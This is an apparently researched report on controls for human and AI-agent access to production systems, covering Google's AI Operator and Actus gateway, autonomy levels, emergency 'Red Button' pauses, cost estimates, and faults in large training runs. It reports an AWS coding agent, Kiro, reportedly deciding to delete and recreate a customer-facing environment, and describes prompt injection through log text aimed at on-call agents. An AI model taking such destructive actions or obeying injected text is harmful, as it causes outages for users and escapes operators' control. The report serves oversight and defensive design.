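Google separates the agent that diagnoses a fault from the system that changes production. The agent, AI Operator, has no direct access to the underlying tools. It sends its proposals to a gateway called Actus, which resembles a safe proxy but checks more about the state of production. A typical incident goes through these steps:

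1. AI Operator receives an alert and runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents.
2. It identifies a likely cause and chooses a remedy, such as redirecting traffic or adding capacity, from a list of tools that Actus offers.
3. Actus turns the proposal into a precise plan and checks it.
4. If the plan passes and the agent has permission to act alone, Actus carries it out. Otherwise, Actus asks an SRE for approval.
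5. Actus monitors whether the change succeeds. AI Operator waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert is still active.

If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the problem is outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts a record of its investigation. Engineers can also watch its reasoning as it works and direct it to look elsewhere.

Actus performs a dry run, which predicts what the plan would do without changing anything. It checks that the plan concerns an open incident and doesn't conflict with any other action in progress. For some remedies, it also checks spare capacity and limits the rate of change across production.

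Suppose the Shakespeare service ran 20 copies in each of three clusters, enough for 6,000 queries a second. Draining one cluster would leave capacity for 4,000, above the peak of 3,470, but draining two would leave only 2,000. If two agents each drained a different cluster at peak, they would together cause an outage, although either drain alone would be safe. At 1,500 queries a second, both could go ahead. The sample policy for Google's Tool Proxy can't distinguish between these two cases.

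A dry run can go out of date, however. In the DynamoDB outage, an Enactor checked its plan, waited, and then applied it without checking again. An agent's plan could likewise become dangerous while it waits for an engineer's approval, so Actus would need to repeat its checks just before acting.

The checks are also better at catching dangerous actions than useless ones. An open incident shows that something is wrong, but not that the proposed remedy will help. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an agent recommends restarting a job. The engineer agrees, but the restart fails. The agent finds that no other job in the cluster is failing, which suggests a fault in the job itself, and traces the fault to a recent configuration change. The restart does no harm, but it uses up time while users are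 still affected.

A request that fails a check normally goes to an SRE, who may be under pressure to approve it. The remaining protection is Google's requirement that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whoever uses it.

### Identities, limits and the Red Button

Google's agents have their own identities and may not use their developers' permanent credentials. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if an agent had those credentials, a single bad prompt could bring down systems that serve users worldwide. An agent receives only the permissions it needs, and only when it needs them.

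Separate identities also let Google reserve some actions for people and trace each change to the agent that made it. If an agent used an engineer's account, the log would not show whether the engineer or the agent had run a command, and the agent might count as the second person in a two-person approval.

Temporary permissions protect agents less well against misleading instructions. The risks listed in the white paper include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. An on-call agent reads logs, which can contain text submitted by outsiders, so an attacker could try to influence it during an incident, when it has its permissions. The fixed checks in Actus help here because they test for spare capacity, which misleading text in a log doesn't change.

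Each agent also has its own rate limits, and circuit breakers stop any agent that keeps repeating an action or uses too many resources. In a severe outage, SREs can use emergency controls called the "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval.

AWS could safely disable DynamoDB's faulty automation because the existing records stayed in place. But pausing an agent halfway through a repair could leave traffic drained from one cluster before another is ready to receive it, so engineers may have to finish the repair.

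Google's plans could make it harder for engineers to stay practiced in manual operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth of the work, and want SREs to design and supervise safety controls instead. Yet AI Operator passes its hardest cases to people, and the Red Button could give them the easy ones too. Malesevic and Heiser want continuity plans to cover AI failures. They also require agents to have automated or manual backups, and the manual ones depend on engineers who still practice the work.

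### How much autonomy Google allows

Google grades its systems on a scale of five levels.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors production | Investigate, decide and act |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests causes | Decide and act |
| L2, partial | Also proposes and carries out changes | Approve each change |
| L3, high | Acts without approval in well-defined situations | Handle unfamiliar problems |
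| L4, full | Manages whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones, and changes its approach if a remedy fails | No required part in the response |

Google places AI Operator at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents, which is a recent change. In Google's podcast, Haria said that the company's agents typically couldn't change production without a person's permission. In January 2026, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas still described a person confirming every change, though they expected this to end as confidence in the agents grew.

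An agent starts at L2 and can move to L3 for a particular kind of incident after a sustained record of choosing the right remedy. Google tests agents nightly on recent incidents for which experts have verified the correct response. Remedies are scored strictly, so a proposed rollback, for example, counts as correct only if it specifies the exact program and version. A language model separately grades the agent's reasoning.

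Good test data was scarce at first. Haria said that for 99% of incidents, Google didn't know what the on-call engineer had done to fix the problem. When an engineer closes an incident, Google now suggests a description of the fix, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. This is quick, but tired engineers may accept a wrong description without checking it.

A high score also doesn't show how much damage the errors would do. An agent that restarts one job unnecessarily in 5% of incidents may be safer than one that drains a busy cluster in 1% of them. Rare harmful actions are difficult to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that an agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 0.1% of incidents, Google would need to see it handle about 3,000 similar incidents in a row without a harmful action. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but probably far fewer of many individual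 kinds. Google hasn't published AI Operator's success rate or how many incidents it has made worse.

### What Google has measured

The published results concern tools that help engineers, not agents that act alone. Both results use mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop the harm to users, even if the underlying fault remains.

One tool gives the on-call engineer a probable cause and suggests how to verify it. Google compared incidents with and without the tool and found that it reduced the mean time to mitigate by 10%.

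Investigation dashboards, which collect the evidence relevant to an incident on one screen, reduced the time by about 44%. This figure applies only to incidents that the dashboards support. If they supported a quarter of all incidents, and those were of average length, the overall reduction would be about 11%. The white paper doesn't explain how Google made this comparison, so part of the difference could reflect the kinds of incidents the dashboards cover.

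Neither figure measures the safety of autonomous action. If an agent ended most outages sooner but occasionally caused a short new one, the mean time to mitigate might improve even as the number of outages rose.

### Outages involving AI agents

In December 2025, an AI agent with an engineer's permissions reportedly caused an outage at AWS, though Amazon denies that AI was to blame. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. AWS normally requires a second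 person's approval, but the engineer didn't need it in this case.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. No customers contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

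The two accounts are largely compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, as Amazon says, but they don't explain why the tool chose to delete the environment. A conventional script would have done so only if somebody had written that instruction. Google's controls address both problems by giving an agent its own limited permissions and a fixed list of remedies. Google's standard remedies include draining traffic, going back to an earlier version, restarting and adding capacity, according to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas. An agent restricted to those four could not have deleted the environment.

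The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. The published details do not show what the agent did.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which lasted six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had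 drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. A person made the final decision, as at Google's L1 and L2, but that did not prevent the error. Limits on how far a change can spread would have helped whether the engineer or the tool had made it.

Conventional automation still causes large outages too. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. In February, an automated clean-up at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, causing a six-hour outage. This is almost the same error as the empty folder name in a hastily written clean-up script. A limit on how many blocks the job could withdraw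 at once would have contained the outage.

AI can also contribute to outages without operating production systems. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, which forces companies to install fixes more often and with less preparation. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that authorities believed the extra patching had led to several outages in November 2026.

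Frequent patching also makes rollback, one of the agents' standard remedies, riskier. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when a program has changed dozens of times in quick succession, returning to an earlier version may remove recent security fixes. An agent that rolls back to end an outage could therefore reopen a security hole. They propose switching off only the faulty feature, or having AI write and deploy a specific fix. A new fix would preserve the earlier ones but put another hurried change into production.

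## What adoption cost and what it saved

Google says Zero Touch Prod saved it far more than it cost, but has published no amount for either. Its main evidence is an estimate that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages. Amazon and Microsoft have each published a large figure about their own efforts, but neither figure measures costs or savings.

### How Google arrived at 13%

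After a serious outage, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a report on what happened and why. Czapiński and Wolafka describe how Google set criteria for which outages were in scope for Zero Touch Prod, used them to classify a sample of postmortems, and extrapolated the results to all postmortems.

The 13% is therefore a judgment about past outages, not a comparison of outage rates before and after Google adopted the rule. Someone had to decide whether a safety check or a proxy would have stopped each mistake. That is easy if an engineer mistyped a cluster's name, but harder if the answer depends on whether a colleague would have noticed a bad setting. People who already know how an outage happened also tend to overestimate how easily someone could have prevented it.

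The 13% is a share of "all outages in scope" in the talk, but of "all Google-evaluated outages" in Google's book on secure systems. Suppose Google had 1,000 outages and 400 were in scope. If the 13% applies only to those 400, the rule could have helped with 52 outages, or about 5% of the total. If it applies to all 1,000, the number is 130. The book's wording fits the larger number better, but Google may have evaluated only the outages in scope.

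The talk calls the sample "statistically relevant" without giving its size. For a random sample of 100 postmortems, the 95% confidence interval around a result of 13% would be about 6% to 20%. For a sample of 1,000, it would be about 11% to 15%. A larger sample would not correct consistent errors of judgment in classifying the postmortems.

Even taken at face value, 13% of outages is a modest share. Beekley and Bird say that changes to production cause most outages. If "most" means at least half, and both claims cover the same outages, Zero Touch Prod could have helped with at most about a quarter of the outages that changes caused. This is plausible because the rule restricts how people make changes, and a reviewed, automated change can still be wrong.

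### What the estimate leaves out

The 13% counts every outage equally, although a few large outages can cause most of a company's outage losses. If the outages in that 13% were three times as costly as the others on average, they would account for 31% of the losses, or 5% if they were a third as costly. Google also doesn't separate the outages that the rule could have prevented from those that the rule could only have made less severe.

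Google also does not report how many outages the new controls caused. A proxy can fail when engineers need it, and a faulty policy can block a repair. If the controls prevented 13 outages in every 100 but caused four new ones, the net reduction would be nine.

Google's claim about money depends on the same estimate, since a company can calculate its savings by multiplying the number of outages avoided by their average cost. Czapiński and Wolafka report that the savings were "significantly higher" than the investment in adopting the rule. They don't say over what period, which matters because the savings recur every year while much of the investment happens once. A project that costs $10 million and saves $3 million a year is still at a loss after three years but ahead after four.

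The claim is still plausible for a company of Google's size, which can use the same proxies and safety checks for many services. The estimate also leaves out a benefit that could be large, a lower risk of unauthorized access to user data. The talk lists this as a separate advantage of safe proxies, and the 13% would not include a data theft that causes no outage.

### The kinds of cost

**Building and maintaining proxies.** Google lists maintenance and operational work first among the drawbacks of safe proxies. Someone has to write and test the policies, keep the proxies running and respond when they fail. But a proxy can add logging and approval to an existing system without major changes to it, even a commercial product whose code the company can't modify. Google therefore considers proxies a potentially cost-effective choice for older systems, but advises teams starting a new project to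 build these controls in from the start.

Beekley and Bird describe an engineer who needs approval to send traffic away from a failing region during an incident. A colleague reviews the exact command, and the whole process "takes a minute". It would take longer if the colleague were asleep or had to study an unfamiliar script. Each interruption may also take more of the colleague's time than the minute spent reading.

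Delay can also weaken the controls. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), which covers the company's wider security program, observes that developers and operators tend to work around requirements that hurt their productivity. A control so slow that people work around it slows work and prevents fewer mistakes than its designers expected.

**Replacing manual procedures.** Automating a procedure can take far more time than it saves each year. Beekley and Bird's team must periodically replace a few credentials that Google's standard automation can't handle because they span several teams' systems. A custom tool would save perhaps two hours a year. If it took one engineer a 40-hour week to build, it would take 20 years to save that much time. The team kept the manual procedure, with a colleague approving each command, and put the tool on its list of future work.

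The team made a similar choice about a release test that requires someone to press a physical button on a security device. Software could imitate the button, but the team instead built a tool that guides a person through the test in a few minutes.

Automation can also be slower than the manual work it replaces. When Beekley and Bird's team adds new machines, a pipeline updates several network services so that traffic can reach the machines. This delays their first jobs by several days. The team accepts the delay because updating the network by hand would be tedious and error-prone.

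Google runs its most sensitive programs on separate groups of machines, which makes it harder to keep every machine busy. Suppose two groups of programs each need 100 machines at their busiest and 60 otherwise, and are never busy at the same time. They could share 160 machines, but running them separately takes 200, or 25% more. Google says the effect is negligible for small groups but might become significant with several large ones.

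To move a machine between groups, Google also has to move all programs off it, restart it and run its most thorough cleaning process, which checks the firmware for tampering. Google needs fewer of these moves because it lets some lower-risk programs run in more than one group, where they use spare capacity.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do. Google uses sandboxes for programs that process data it can't trust, such as video files or code from outsiders. Sandboxes use extra processing power and memory, and can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the program and the type of sandbox. If efficiency fell by 15%, work that needed 100 machines would need about 118.

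The last two costs come from Google's wider effort to protect production, and a company could follow Zero Touch Prod without separate machines or sandboxes. It is unclear whether Google included either cost when it compared its savings with its investment.

### When the controls pay for themselves

On outages alone, a company comes out ahead if

A > B/T + R + D

where A is the outage losses that the controls avoid each year, minus the losses from any outages they cause. B is the cost of building the controls, and T is the number of years the company expects to use them. R is the yearly running cost, including extra machines, and D is the yearly cost of delay.

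This example is invented, except for the 13%. It assumes a company that loses $20 million a year to 40 outages, each lasting 100 minutes and costing $500,000. An engineer costs the company $300,000 a year, or $150 an hour. The controls prevent half of the outages in the 13% and halve the damage from the others.

| Item | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided (A) | All losses from 6.5% of outages and half the losses from another 6.5% | $1,950,000 |
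| Build cost (B/T) | 12 engineers for one year, spread over five years | $720,000 |
| Running cost (R) | Two engineers, and $150,000 for extra machines | $750,000 |
| Delay (D) | 10,000 approvals that each use ten minutes of staff time | $250,000 |

The costs total $1.72 million, so the company gains $230,000 a year. It would break even if the controls prevented 8.6% of its outage losses.

Small changes in these assumptions would erase most or all of the gain. If the proxy caused one average outage a year, the company would lose $270,000. If the controls helped with 11% of outages instead of 13%, it would lose $70,000, and it would be hard to tell those two shares apart even with a sample of 1,000 postmortems. Waiting for approval could also make outages longer. One extra minute in every remaining outage would cost about $187,000, most of the gain.

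The running cost assumes that an existing team can handle night-time calls about the proxy. If the proxy needed its own on-call rotation, the 14 people in Czapiński and Wolafka's staffing model would cost $4.2 million a year, more than twice what the controls save. These people could do other work between calls, so the full amount need not be counted as a cost of the proxy.

Security benefits could reverse that result. If the controls reduced the yearly chance of a $50 million data theft from 2% to 1%, they would be worth another $500,000 a year on average. A company whose savings from fewer outages barely exceed the cost of the controls might therefore adopt them mainly for security, though it would have even less data to check that estimate.

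### How long adoption took and how Google tracked it

Google had already invested in Zero Touch Prod by the time of the 2019 talk. In June 2024, Google said that individual services might still need more time to adopt its latest controls. So even a company that wrote most of its own tools hadn't finished adoption after more than four years.

Beekley and Bird's team, which runs privacy and security services, began enforcing its full order of preference for changes only at the start of 2022. Beekley and Bird report that the team's manual access to production fell by half from the previous year. They use "manual access" to mean commands that an engineer runs directly once a colleague has approved them.

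Beekley and Bird don't give the number of commands or say how many outages the team had. Some of the missing commands may have been automated, while others may have moved to tools that guide a person through the work. Either would be progress under the policy, but the result doesn't show how much safer the service became. One team's experience may also be unusual, a caution they give about their whole talk.

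To track adoption across a company, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest several measures, including:

- The number of people in production groups
- How often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency
- How often safety checks refuse a change

They recommend combining such measures into a "ZTP level" for each service and showing it on dashboards, so that managers can see which services are behind. McCarthy (2024) has a similar scale for access to cloud systems, whose first stages are "initial" and "foundational".

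Each measure can mislead on its own. The number of people in production groups can fall to zero while the same people request temporary membership every day. A drop in refusals could mean that engineers are making fewer mistakes, or that fewer changes are going through the safety checks. A company can tell the two apart by also counting the changes the checks examine.

Beekley and Bird's team regularly practices its emergency procedure. If a company counted such drills as real uses, its best-prepared teams would get a worse score. Drills also take staff time, as does reviewing real uses.

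Combining the measures into one level makes services easier to compare but can hide their weaknesses. If a service with no permanent members but weak safety checks received the same level as one with strong checks and 14 permanent members, managers would need the separate measures to know what to fix. Google hasn't published how it defines its levels or how many services have reached each one.

### Amazon's 80% target

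Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, told a London conference in 2016 that he wanted an "80% reduction of staff access to data" even though the business was doubling. He wanted this because people make mistakes and attackers steal their credentials. ITPro's *AWS eliminates human interactions with its customers' data* (2016) reported the remark and his statement that he had automated many procedures that year.

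The target was more ambitious than it may sound, because if the business doubled while total access fell by 80%, access per unit of business would fall by 90%. Schmidt's phrase could refer to the number of people with access, the number of times they used it or the amount of data they could see. Suppose 1,000 employees each look at customer data once a year. AWS could cut the number of people with access to 200, an 80% reduction, and have each of them look five times a year. Attackers would have fewer accounts to steal, but there would be just as many opportunities for a typing error.

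ITPro gives neither a starting number nor a result, so the 80% is evidence of what AWS intended and not of what it achieved.

Schmidt had described the method in a December 2014 magazine interview, which AWS's *A CIO Perspective on Security in the Cloud* reprints. He said that every week AWS was reducing the number of people with access to customers' information. If someone had to do a task more than once or twice, AWS considered building a tool to do it. Beekley and Bird's team used a looser standard when it left a recurring task manual because automation would save little time. Schmidt's standard makes more sense if the main benefit is keeping people away from the data, since even a rare task requires somebody to have access.

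Schmidt also argued that tools "rarely go wrong" and do the same thing every time. The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 shows the limits of that argument.

AWS later made individual teams responsible for the reduction. In a summary of its security practices that draws on a 2017 talk by Schmidt, AWS says all service teams take on specific goals to remove human access to systems and data. It presents this as a non-negotiable minimum requirement but doesn't report how many teams met their goals.

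AWS now describes what staff can't do instead of giving a percentage. According to AWS's *Operator access*, support staff have no access to customer data. They help customers using dedicated roles with published permissions. Each customer can disable these roles, and AWS logs every use. This description is more useful to a customer than the 80% target, because the customer can read the permissions and check the log. *Operator access* doesn't state what AWS spent to restrict staff access.

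### Microsoft's 34,000 engineers

Microsoft has published the largest figure for effort. It said in September 2024 that it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its Secure Future Initiative, which it launched in November 2023 to improve security throughout the company. Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers at the time, so this was equivalent to as much as a third of them. Most of the work probably had little to do with staff access to production.

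Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) adds that this meant 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. At the $300,000 a year used in the invented example, that labor would cost more than $9 billion. Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) still cited the 34,000 figure in November.

The initiative has six parts, which cover identities, the isolation of production, networks, engineering systems, the detection of threats, and the response to them. Several of the changes reported in 2024 did limit what staff could do:

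- Software began detecting permanent access to production, then removed it automatically where possible or prompted someone to investigate.
- Microsoft restricted access to crash dumps from production, which are copies of a program's memory that can contain passwords and other secrets.
- Administrators of its software development projects lost their permanent administrative access.
- Microsoft began reviewing access to its engineering systems every 180 days.

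Microsoft also disabled SSH for its internal code repositories. Programmers use SSH with a repository mainly to transfer source code, so this change is not evidence that Microsoft, like Google, withdrew shell access to production machines.

Much of the other work is not directly related to staff access. By September 2024, Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants. In July 2026, it reported that it had revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources and was using automation to fix about 3 million container vulnerabilities a month. As part of the initiative, Microsoft also aims to have new encryption intended to withstand quantum computers in its critical products by 2029.

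Microsoft doesn't say how much of the effort went into controlling staff access. A 2% share would be about 620 years of work, and a 20% share about 6,200. The total is therefore almost useless for estimating the effort required for something like Zero Touch Prod, but it does show how much work a large company may find once it starts looking for weak security.

The initiative is also far from finished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives had reached their target, three were close and 12 had made significant progress. Campus Technology counted 28 objectives in April 2025. If the number hasn't changed, that leaves 10 in none of those groups more than two and a half years after the launch. Microsoft had warned in 2024 that compliance with many of its standards would never reach 100%, because the amount of work changes as the company makes progress.

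### Smaller companies

Smaller companies have published much less about their costs. McCarthy, who helped build the infrastructure security program at the design software company Figma, says that engineers commonly come to rely on daily access to production, even at companies with strong security and modern cloud systems. McCarthy's guide recommends finding out why and how people use production before choosing controls. It then covers how to use existing AWS services to provide temporary access and run operational scripts more safely, but gives no costs or outage figures.

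Beekley and Bird compare their team's policy with Fidelity's and say that nobody at Fidelity has permanent access to production. Fidelity is a large financial company, so its example shows that the policy is possible outside the technology industry, but it doesn't show that a small company can afford it.

A small company has fewer outages to prevent, but building a proxy may cost it nearly as much as it would a large company. If the company in the invented example had four outages a year instead of 40, the controls would prevent $195,000 in losses, which is less than the cost of one engineer and too little to justify building and running its own proxies. Temporary access through its cloud provider might still be worthwhile, because the provider has already built most of the system.

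Approval can also be harder to arrange. Czapiński and Wolafka assume two people on duty at a time, so an engineer can ask a colleague for approval even at night. A company with only one engineer on call would have to wake somebody else or let that engineer act alone. It could reduce the problem by exempting a few safe repairs from approval, such as restarting a single server.

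## What people do to a live training run

Google, Amazon and Microsoft developed most of the controls described so far for services that answer users' requests. A training run, which produces an AI model, is a single job that can occupy thousands of processors for months. Software now handles most of the hardware faults that interrupt training. People still diagnose some hangs and wrong results, and they regularly stop healthy runs to change the code, data or settings.

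### Thousands of processors in step

Large models usually train on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. At each step, the GPUs process a batch of text and calculate gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) to predict the text better. They then combine their gradients and update the model before the next step begins. If one GPU stops, the others soon have to wait for it, and one slow GPU can slow down thousands of others.

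The job periodically saves a checkpoint to limit how much work it can lose. After a failure, software or an operator finds the faulty machine and replaces it. The job then reconnects its processors, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) measured the time lost to failures on a cluster of 63 machines with 504 GPUs, of which the main job used 480. For most of the run, the job saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. The average failure lost 59 minutes of progress, and reloading took another 33 minutes. Together, these wasted more than 700 hours of GPU time per failure, not counting time spent looking for the cause.

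Failures become more frequent as runs grow. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

That way of working breaks down on larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that a Meta run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They instead divide the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data. When one group fails, the others continue. The failed group later copies the current model from them and contributes a gradient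 of zero for the step it missed, so all the copies match again. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful training time to 80%.

### What interrupts a run

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what goes wrong. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, recorded incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. The table totals the incidents in each category.

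| Category | What it includes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failures | Faults that leave a clear sign, such as a GPU error or a full disk | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Implicit failures | Hangs, unexplained slowdowns and invalid results | 6,096 | 11.0% |
| Manual restarts | Deliberate changes to code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

These categories roughly match the reasons people intervene in a run, which are to recover from hardware faults, to diagnose hangs or wrong results, and to change the code, data or settings. The match is inexact because an explicit error may come from someone's code rather than the hardware. ByteDance traced 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it shouldn't have, and found that faulty infrastructure caused 21 and programming or configuration errors caused 41.

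The 17.3% is a share of incidents, not of jobs. There were about 55,000 incidents among 778,135 jobs, so at least 93% of the jobs had none. Large jobs are interrupted far more often. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, an average of under nine hours each. Infrastructure faults and deliberate changes both contributed, but Wan and colleagues don't say how many restarts each caused.

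ByteDance manages its training jobs with a system called ByteRobust, which identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. These numbers are slightly lower than the incident counts in the table. Wan and colleagues don't establish that both sets of counts cover the same jobs and months, so the ratio between them, about 96%, may not be the share of failures that ByteRobust catches.

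### Recovering from hardware faults

Automation has taken over most of this work. Llama 3 training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times over 54 days, but Meta's engineers needed to intervene significantly only three times.

ByteRobust can detect a lost GPU in about ten seconds, whereas a job without such checks might wait ten minutes for a timeout. It then replaces the machine with a spare that has already passed its tests. ByteDance estimates the probability that a machine fails in a day, uses a binomial distribution to model the number of failures, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. This model assumes that machines fail independently. When a network switch takes down 32 machines at once, that assumption fails and the system has to find the remaining replacements elsewhere.

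*SIGMA* (2025) describes how quickly automation took over recovery from failures on a new cluster. Microsoft's team trained models on about 2,000 AI processors of a recent type whose faults were still poorly understood. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures resolved without a person rose from 43.47% to 97.83%. The average time from interruption to resumed training fell from 2.5 hours to about ten minutes.

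The starting figure is uncertain because the team also writes that recovery in March depended entirely on operators. The team gives no counts. Handling 45 of 46 failures successfully would produce the 97.83% result, so the last few percentage points may represent very few incidents. The improvement is still too large to dismiss, but it applies only to hardware.

Sometimes restarting the job is enough. For instance, a temporary network fault may leave a job stuck after the network has recovered. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) notes that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU system.

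Lablup's report compares chains of automatic retries, which restart training without knowing why it failed, with sessions that people started by hand. Four of 12 chains (33.3%) got training going again, against 13 of 104 manual starts (12.5%). The comparison is unfair, as Lablup partly acknowledges, because a chain gets several attempts and a manual start gets one. The 12 chains included 61 retries. If each successful chain had one successful retry, about 7% of retries worked, which is lower than the manual rate.

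Automatic retries are still useful because they continue at night and on weekends. They typically ran 11 minutes apart, while people took anywhere from no time to more than seven hours to start another session. But one chain of retries failed 30 times in a row, and most unsuccessful chains had software or network problems that restarting couldn't fix. In another episode, retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after replacing hardware, so the cluster didn't have the 60 machines the job required.

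Operators on the same cluster also improvised a way to keep suspect machines out of the main job. They started small jobs on those machines so that the scheduler would treat them as occupied. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions. The method worked, but it used up the cluster's only three spares, so recovery could take longer when another machine failed.

### Diagnosing hangs and wrong results

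A hung job can be harder to repair than a crashed one because it stops without an error message, and every machine appears to be waiting for another. One hang at ByteDance took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, while faults with clear error messages typically took two to 15 minutes to locate.

ByteRobust now compares stack traces, which record what each process was doing when it stopped. Healthy machines usually have identical traces, so the system looks for outliers and removes the whole group of machines that the outliers all belong to. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, it may remove eight machines to get rid of one or two faulty ones. This temporarily wastes some good hardware but lets thousands of other GPUs resume work.

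In one case, the system removed six machines after a job hung during a test of the model, so the run could continue while engineers investigated the fault. Days of further testing showed that two of the six had defective GPUs.

Meta has automated much of the same search. Its tool takes less than five seconds to find which GPUs the rest of the job is waiting for, even on more than 32,000 GPUs. Engineers tested it by causing about 1,500 failures on smaller jobs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But faults that engineers know how to create may be easier to find than new ones.

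Wrong results are harder to deal with. In silent data corruption, a processor miscalculates but reports no fault. The processors then share the bad result, so it can spread through the whole model. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to this problem. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models.

In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible damage was that 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. Engineers used the position of those parameters to find the machine that had stored them.

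ByteDance has a way to search for such a machine without understanding the fault. It divides the machines into groups, and each group runs a reduced version of the job to see which one fails. It then repeats the test with different groups. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23:

1. The first test puts machine x in group ⌊x/4⌋, so each group contains four consecutive numbers. Group 3, with machines 12 to 15, fails.
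2. The second test groups the machines by the remainder when x is divided by 6. The group with remainder 1 fails, which contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19.
3. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so the system removes it.

This works if only one machine is faulty and the fault appears in both tests. Some faults are harder to reproduce. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the GPUs causing an intermittent calculation error.

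An apparent hardware problem can also turn out to be a mistake in the model's design. The SIGMA team describes three failures that took four, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. The first came from a numerical bug in the software, and the other two from poor choices about the model and its settings. The last wasted 15 days of training because the damage built up unnoticed. The team later used an early warning sign in the model's parameters to catch a similar problem at step 6,000 instead of step 30,000.

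Some problems appear only when a training run reaches full size. On Lablup's cluster, loading the training data took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes, although tests on two to four machines had shown no major problem. Staff from the companies responsible for the model, the infrastructure, the hardware and the storage had to compare their measurements to find the cause. The job was making huge numbers of small, scattered requests to a storage system suited to large, orderly ones. Changes to both the data files and the storage system cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

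### Changing a run that works

An earlier study, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), listed three reasons to restart a job: an error, a stuck process, and a sudden rise in the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text). ByteDance's 9,582 manual restarts add a fourth reason: engineers think they can improve the run.

ByteDance begins with a simple version of the training code and makes it faster while the run continues. In two large jobs, these changes made useful calculation 25% and 58% faster than at the start. Engineers also change the mixture of data as training moves from general text to mathematics, programming or long documents. After some restarts, they repeat a few steps to check that the new code gives exactly the same loss as the old.

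ByteRobust installs these changes through what Wan and colleagues call hot updates, which stop the job but leave its machines and software environment in place. Urgent fixes take effect immediately, while less urgent changes wait until the next failure, when the job would have to restart anyway, or until a time limit, normally 24 hours, expires. A database records every change.

On 16,384 GPUs, a hot update took 65 seconds, while stopping the job and scheduling it from scratch took 768 seconds, so each hot update saves about 3,200 GPU-hours. Keeping the same machines also makes the next failure easier to interpret, because engineers can rule out a newly added machine as the cause.

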